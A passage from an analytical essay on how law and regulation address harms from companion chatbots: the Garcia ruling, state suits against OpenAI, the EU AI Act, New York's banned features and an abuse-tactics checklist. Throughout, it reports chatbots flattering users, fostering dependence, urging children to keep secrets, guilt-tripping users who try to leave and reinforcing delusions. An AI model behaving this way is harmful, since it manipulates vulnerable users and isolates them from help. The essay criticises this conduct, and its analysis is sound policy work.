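Families in the United States have sued in civil court, where several kinds of claim don't require intent. The leading ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the case brought by Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida signed it on 20 May 2025. The defendants had asked her to dismiss the case, so she assumed that Garcia's allegations were true and decided only whether they could support a legal claim.

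Conway dismissed one claim for good, the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. It failed for two reasons. First, the conduct wasn't "outrageous" in the legal sense, which in Florida typically requires offensive physical contact, and everything had happened through Sewell's phone and other devices. Second, even if the conduct had been outrageous, it was directed at Sewell and not at his mother, who wasn't present. Neither reason depended on whether anyone at Character.AI meant to hurt Sewell. Recklessness is enough for this claim in Florida, and Conway didn't decide whether anyone had been reckless.

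The first reason would also be a problem for a woman whose partner had controlled her for years by text message. On this point, Florida law is close to treating physical attack as the measure of abuse, a view Evan Stark spent his career arguing against.

The negligence claim survived, but Garcia's argument about control didn't help it. Florida law can make someone responsible for preventing a suicide if they have taken custody and control of the person, as a hospital does with a patient. Garcia conceded that the defendants had no physical custody of her son and relied on the company's control over its app, but Conway noted that she cited no authority for this. Conway instead based the duty on the ordinary rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk, and is in a position to control it, must take precautions. Under that rule, the company could owe Sewell a duty of care without having control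 over him.

Conway also allowed the claims for product liability, failure to warn, unfair trade practices and unjust enrichment, and a claim under a Florida statute against intentionally simulating sexual activity online for a child under 16. That statute requires intention, so a plaintiff can get past this stage even where intention matters.

Some of the surviving claims would have been hard to win. The trade-practices claim depended partly on the allegation that Sewell believed the characters were real. Kevin Roose had reported that Sewell knew the persona wasn't a real person, and a jury would have had to decide what he believed.

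### Products, words and who meant them

Courts don't usually treat ideas as products, so readers generally can't sue a publisher by claiming that a novel's ideas are a product defect. Judge Conway treated the Character.AI app as a product only to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. Her examples of alleged design defects include the lack of age checks or a way to report problems, and characters with human mannerisms, such as stuttering and pretending to type.

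That division is hard to apply to the messages that sound most like abuse, because the same sentence could fall on either side depending on how it came about. "Stay loyal to me" is an expression, but if the company had trained the model on a score that favours possessive replies, the choice of score would look like design, and Garcia's lawyers would have wanted to see the training records. The design complaint is weaker if the line came from a jealous character written by a user.

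The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves decisions to a language model.

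A company facing a claim that requires intent can argue that nobody there chose the chatbot's words, but that argument also makes it harder to say whose speech they are. The company's best response is to rely on the rights of readers. People may have a right to read text that interests them even if no one meant it, just as they can read an anonymous pamphlet without knowing what its writer had in mind.

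The free-speech group FIRE objects on its page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that Conway gave the question only "a cursory analysis". The objection has some force, since she faulted the defendants for not explaining why the output is speech but didn't fully answer the question herself. Her ruling doesn't bind other courts.

No higher court will review it. The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, and the plaintiffs dismissed the case with prejudice on 15 October, so they can't bring it again. According to Moen, at least one other family's agreement was part of a global settlement with numerous claimants, which a California probate court approved in July.

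Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy three days before the dismissal. It plans to sell itself under the court's supervision, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026). *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (KSTE, 2026) describes the first deal, for some of its assets. Bankruptcy usually pauses private lawsuits, though states can generally continue to enforce their consumer laws. If a family wins in court years after a death, the company may have little money left to pay them.

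That makes the claims against richer partners important. Garcia had also sued Google for helping Character.AI to do wrong, a claim that requires actual knowledge of the wrong rather than carelessness. Conway let it proceed because Google's researchers had allegedly warned about the dangers of such models. A company's internal research can thus become evidence against it, which unfortunately gives companies a reason to avoid doing such research.

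### Consumer protection

The newest lawsuits mostly avoid the question of what a chatbot or its maker intended. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Florida had sued in June, and British Columbia in September.

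The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice. Arizona's suit comes closest to alleging isolation. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the state alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. OpenAI replies that it has built child safety protections into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. No court had ruled on any of these suits by late October.

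Consumer law generally doesn't require proof that a company meant to deceive. The Florida test that Conway applied requires a deceptive act or unfair practice, causation and actual damages. Idaho's statute covers businesses that know, or with due care should know, that they are misleading people. This is close to the English "ought to know" test, but doesn't require a personal relationship.

The states accuse OpenAI of acting deliberately anyway. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs calls ChatGPT "a tool that feigns human compassion to collect" children's data. According to the Miami Herald, the complaint portrays a product deliberately designed to foster emotional dependence. Alleging a deliberate plan makes the case more compelling to a judge and may raise the penalty. But of the counts that Quartz (2026) lists, only fraudulent misrepresentation clearly depends on what OpenAI knew or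 intended. The others are deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, product liability and public nuisance.

Suits like these can work. Fortune reports that in August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over teenagers and social media that included safety measures. But such suits fit some harms much better than others. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe and knew otherwise, this is exactly the kind of wrong that consumer law covers. If ChatGPT slowly became the only one a teenager confided in, the lawyers have to argue that this was an unfair practice, which is possible but less familiar. A company could also remedy a false claim of safety by no longer making it.

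### Attributing intention to AI conduct

Allan Brooks's lawyers locate the intention in OpenAI's decisions. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) attributes his crisis to the company's "deliberate design choices" and alleges that OpenAI knew its product would cause some users to suffer depression and psychosis. It also alleges that OpenAI intentionally cut safety testing short. The complaint combines deliberate choices with knowledge of harm, but a company can shorten its tests on purpose without wanting anyone to become ill, as a driver can speed on purpose without wanting to hit anyone. The law often still punishes the driver, but for dangerous driving rather than murder.

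Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, propose that courts sometimes treat the AI system's own conduct as intentional. They argue that intent in law has never been a report on someone's inner life. An American court once held a man to the sale of his farm although he said he had signed as a joke, because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would have courts consider five factors:

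- whether the system acts on its own initiative
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- whether anyone can explain its behaviour
- whether it operates in a risky setting or deals with vulnerable people

The same conduct could then count as intentional in a negligence case but not in a criminal trial. People or companies would always bear the consequences, much as an employer is liable for what an employee does at work. Gervais and Nay reject legal personhood for AI, partly because it could help those people or companies shift the blame.

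Only the first two factors are evidence of an aim. A system doesn't become more purposeful because nobody understands it or because the user is a child. These are good reasons to make the company pay or prove that it was careful, but a court can do either without finding that anything was intentional. Gervais and Nay themselves mention the law on animals, under which the owner of a dog known to bite is liable for the next bite without anyone having to establish what the dog intended. They reply that AI is different because engineers choose its objectives. That seems right, but it supports holding the company liable for its choice of objective.

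They are also too quick to say that when a chatbot built for "session time" exploits users' emotions, the harm is "the successful execution of the design goal." The goal was longer sessions, and the harm may be a side effect. Their account of recklessness fits such cases better. Someone is reckless if they know about a serious, unjustified risk and go ahead anyway, and deliberately avoiding finding out can count as knowing. OpenAI's failure to test for sycophancy in April 2025 looks more like carelessness than deliberate avoidance, but a company that skipped such a test today would have less excuse.

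Judge Conway made no findings of fact in the Garcia ruling, because she was ruling on allegations. Their description of the court as finding that the app's design foreseeably made children emotionally dependent therefore needs some caution.

### Rules that look at effects

The EU's AI Act covers effect as well as intention. It prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people. The ban covers a system only if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and in doing so causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

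Intention still matters despite the word "effect", because the Act refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques. But the preamble says that a provider need not intend significant harm, and the European Commission's guidelines say that a system can pick up manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. So a company probably couldn't defend a guilt-inducing chatbot by showing that it learned the behaviour in training. A separate ban on exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation doesn't use the word "purposefully". It clearly covers children, but it is less clear whether loneliness counts as a social situation.

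The harm threshold excludes most of what researchers have measured. A chatbot's emotional appeal that delays a user's exit by a minute distorts their behaviour, but no regulator would call that significant harm. Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT could qualify if its flattery counts as a manipulative technique. The preamble does include harms that build up over time, so many small distortions could together amount to a breach if someone can prove that their combined harm is significant.

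The Act gives injured users no damages. A new EU directive on product liability helps them more, because it treats software as a product, covers medically recognized psychological harm and doesn't require proof of fault. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

New York's legislators chose a list. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets out twelve "unsafe" features that a company may not offer to anyone under 18. A feature is unsafe if "at any point" it does one of the listed things. Several of them could have come from a leaflet about abusive partners:

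- encouraging the child to keep the conversations secret, to "self-isolate", or not to seek help from appropriate adults
- making emotional appeals
- flattering the child
- implying a personal relationship with the child
- using personal matters that the child mentioned more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session

The text doesn't require intention for any of these. Output counts as deceptive if it has the "capacity or tendency to deceive" children, including credulous ones. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Users can't sue under the law, although an earlier version would have let them, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). Under the bill text, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Bot Mutiny also saw a report of a June start and couldn't reconcile the two.

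Twelve states, including New York, had already passed milder laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) finds that all twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for users who mention suicide. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine start in 2027. Ten of the twelve add protections for children, mostly by requiring "reasonable measures" against harms such as sexual content and emotional manipulation.

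Connecticut's rule is stricter. A company may not offer an AI companion to children if it is reasonably foreseeable that the companion "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A language model is capable of producing almost any text, however rarely, so a literal reading would come close to banning AI companions for children.

China's rules for human-like AI services have been in force since July 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 barred companies from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. That ban depends on intention, and a company could simply avoid writing such a goal down. Other parts of the draft were easier to check. Companies had to remind users to take a break after two hours, and emotional companion services had to let users leave on request, which directly addresses the clingy goodbyes.

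| Legal route | State of mind required | Harm it reaches | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coercive control offences | From "ought to know" to intent | Sustained control within a close relationship | Companies and chatbots |
| Emotional distress (Florida) | Intent or recklessness | Severe distress from outrageous conduct | Most harm done by words |
| Negligence | None, but the company must have been careless | Injury from a foreseeable risk | Harm that nobody can trace to the product |
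| Strict product liability (Florida) | None | Injury from a defect in the app | Ideas expressed in the app |
| Consumer protection | Often none, or "should know" | Deception and unfair practices | Slow harm without a false claim is harder to fit |
| EU AI Act | Objective or effect, though techniques must often be "purposeful" | Significant harm through distorted decisions | Smaller harms, and compensation |
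| New York's list | None | Listed features offered to children | Adults who have proved their age |

### Flattery, free speech and age checks

New York's Assembly passed the bill unanimously, despite what its sponsor called significant opposition from tech and business groups (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told Levy (2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*) that several categories are broadly worded or undefined, and that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

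The law doesn't define "flattery", for example. A chatbot tutor that tells a child "Well done, that's right" after a correct answer is accurate, but if it calls her weak essay brilliant, it is flattering her. A definition that considered whether the praise was accurate would separate the two cases. Researchers already compare chatbots' judgments with people's, as Cheng and colleagues did with Reddit disputes, so a regulator could measure how often a chatbot praises work that teachers consider poor.

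The words "at any point" make the vagueness more serious. Suppose a chatbot wrongly flatters a child in one of every 10,000 replies, and children send it a million messages a day. If each of those 100 daily lapses counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 million a day. Because the law bans providing features, a court might count violations differently, and the attorney general would probably not sue over such a low rate, but a company can't rely on either.

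The twelve-hour limit on personal information prevents a companion chatbot from storing a child's insecurities and using them later, but it may also do harm. If a girl tells the chatbot on Monday that she has stopped eating and on Wednesday that she feels dizzy, the chatbot can't connect the two. New York's separate rules on suicide and self-harm remain in force, but they deal with what a user says openly. An exception for using personal information to get the child help would fix this.

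If courts decide that chatbots' output is speech, much of the list will be vulnerable to First Amendment challenges. A ban on opinions and emotional appeals restricts speech because of its content, and American courts rarely uphold such restrictions. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. In 2025 it upheld age checks for pornography sites, but it relied on the state's power to keep sexual material from children, which doesn't cover non-sexual speech such as compliments. Rules about what a company may train for, or about how easily a user can leave, should be easier to defend in court than rules about what a chatbot may say. The training rules are also harder to enforce from outside, because only the company can see its training.

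The age checks affect adults too. A company that wants to offer the listed features to anyone in New York must first establish that the user isn't a child, and it can't rely on the user's word. This closes the loophole that Kentucky alleges in its complaint, that a false birth date was enough to get past Character.AI's ban. But a lonely 70-year-old widower will also have to prove his age before his AI companion may remember his late wife's name. The law requires companies to delete the information afterwards and to offer at least one method that needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous. Those protections are sensible, though people who are embarrassed about having an AI companion may not trust them.

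The list doesn't protect adults once they have passed the check. Brooks was an adult, and Zane Shamblin was 23. The disclosure rules in the other state laws cover adults, but they would probably have made little difference, since most chatbot users know they aren't talking to a person.

Lists also share a weakness with the incident-by-incident policing that Stark criticized. A list applies to particular messages or features, so a reviewer could miss a harmful pattern of messages that are fine on their own, like the remark to Shamblin about his mother's birthday.

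### A general duty of care

The alternative is the general duty of care that Fraser and colleagues propose. The company would have to take reasonable steps to find and reduce foreseeable harm to users, whichever feature caused it. Similarly, a regulator can make a factory monitor a river for pollution without showing that the owner meant to harm anyone.

For a chatbot company, reasonable steps might include testing for sycophancy before every release and checking how the heaviest users are doing. In the chat histories that Nguyen and colleagues studied, a handful contained most of the signs of overreliance, so an average over all users would hide the people who most need attention. The company would also have to act on what it found and keep records that an outsider could inspect. If it learned that a goodbye message was making people cancel plans with friends, it would have to change the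 message without anyone needing to prove what it had intended.

Negligence law already imposes something like this, and Conway accepted it for the purposes of Garcia's claim. But a negligence suit comes after the injury, and the family has to prove that the chatbot caused it, which is very hard in cases of suicide. A regulator could act earlier, on evidence from many users. California has moved in this direction with a law, signed in September 2026, under which companies must assess how their chatbots could endanger children, document what they did to remove those dangers and let an independent auditor check the work.

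The word "reasonable" is at first no clearer than "flattery", but courts have given it a meaning in thousands of negligence cases, and a regulator can publish standards as evidence comes in. The worse dangers are that companies would satisfy the duty with paperwork, or become so cautious that their companion chatbots turned lonely people away. A company should therefore have to weigh benefits as well as harms, including the comfort that some isolated users get. Nobody yet knows what rate of harm a careful company could achieve, because the studies don't exist, but the duty would at least oblige companies to help produce them.

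A short list of banned designs should accompany the duty of care, because the duty leaves room to argue about designs that should be banned outright. The list should include chatbots that tell children to keep secrets from their parents, since no company needs that feature.

### Using the tactics of abuse as a checklist

The abuse concepts can help drafters write that list even if no chatbot or company is an abuser. People who have left controlling partners know what made leaving harder, and a message that makes it harder to leave when a partner sends it may have the same effect when software sends it. Drafters can take each tactic, look for a chatbot design that matches it, and check for evidence of harm.

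| Tactic | Design that a rule could ban | On New York's list? | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation | Telling users to keep chats secret or to avoid people who could help | Yes | Messages quoted in lawsuits; frequency unknown |
| Obstructing exit | Answering a goodbye with guilt or a refusal | Partly, as an emotional appeal | Common on five of the six apps in one audit |
| Intimidation | Saying that the persona will die if the user leaves | Partly, as an emotional appeal | A few quoted messages |
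| Degradation | Insulting a user who didn't choose a cruel character | No | Replika screenshots; Kentucky's allegations |
| Exploitation | Selling something in the middle of an emotional appeal | Only the appeal | Users' complaints and a few described cases |
| Gaslighting | Blaming the user's memory or sanity for the chatbot's own mistake | No | A few recorded cases; frequency unknown |

The checklist reveals real gaps in New York's law, which has nothing specific on insults, purchases or telling a child that her memory is wrong. But the checklist would be inadequate on its own, because it omits false praise, the behaviour with the best experimental evidence against it. New York's drafters did include flattery. Someone working only from the experiences of abused partners might have seen flattery as a stage before the cruelty starts, and missed that with a chatbot it can be the whole problem.

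The rules should describe what the chatbot does and leave out words like "gaslighting" and "coercive". A company can argue for years about whether its chatbot coerced anyone. It is much easier to establish whether the chatbot told a user who had said goodbye that leaving would hurt it. De Freitas and colleagues tested this with 200 conversations per app, and a regulator could do the same. If none of the 200 goodbyes produced such a reply, the regulator could be about 95% confident that the true rate in similar conversations was below 1.5%.

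The ban needs an exception for fiction, because some adults choose personas like "Abuser husband", and a novelist may want a convincing villain. The ban could apply to children in all cases, and to adults unless they had clearly chosen a cruel character. Even then, the character should stop when the user steps out of the story and asks it to.
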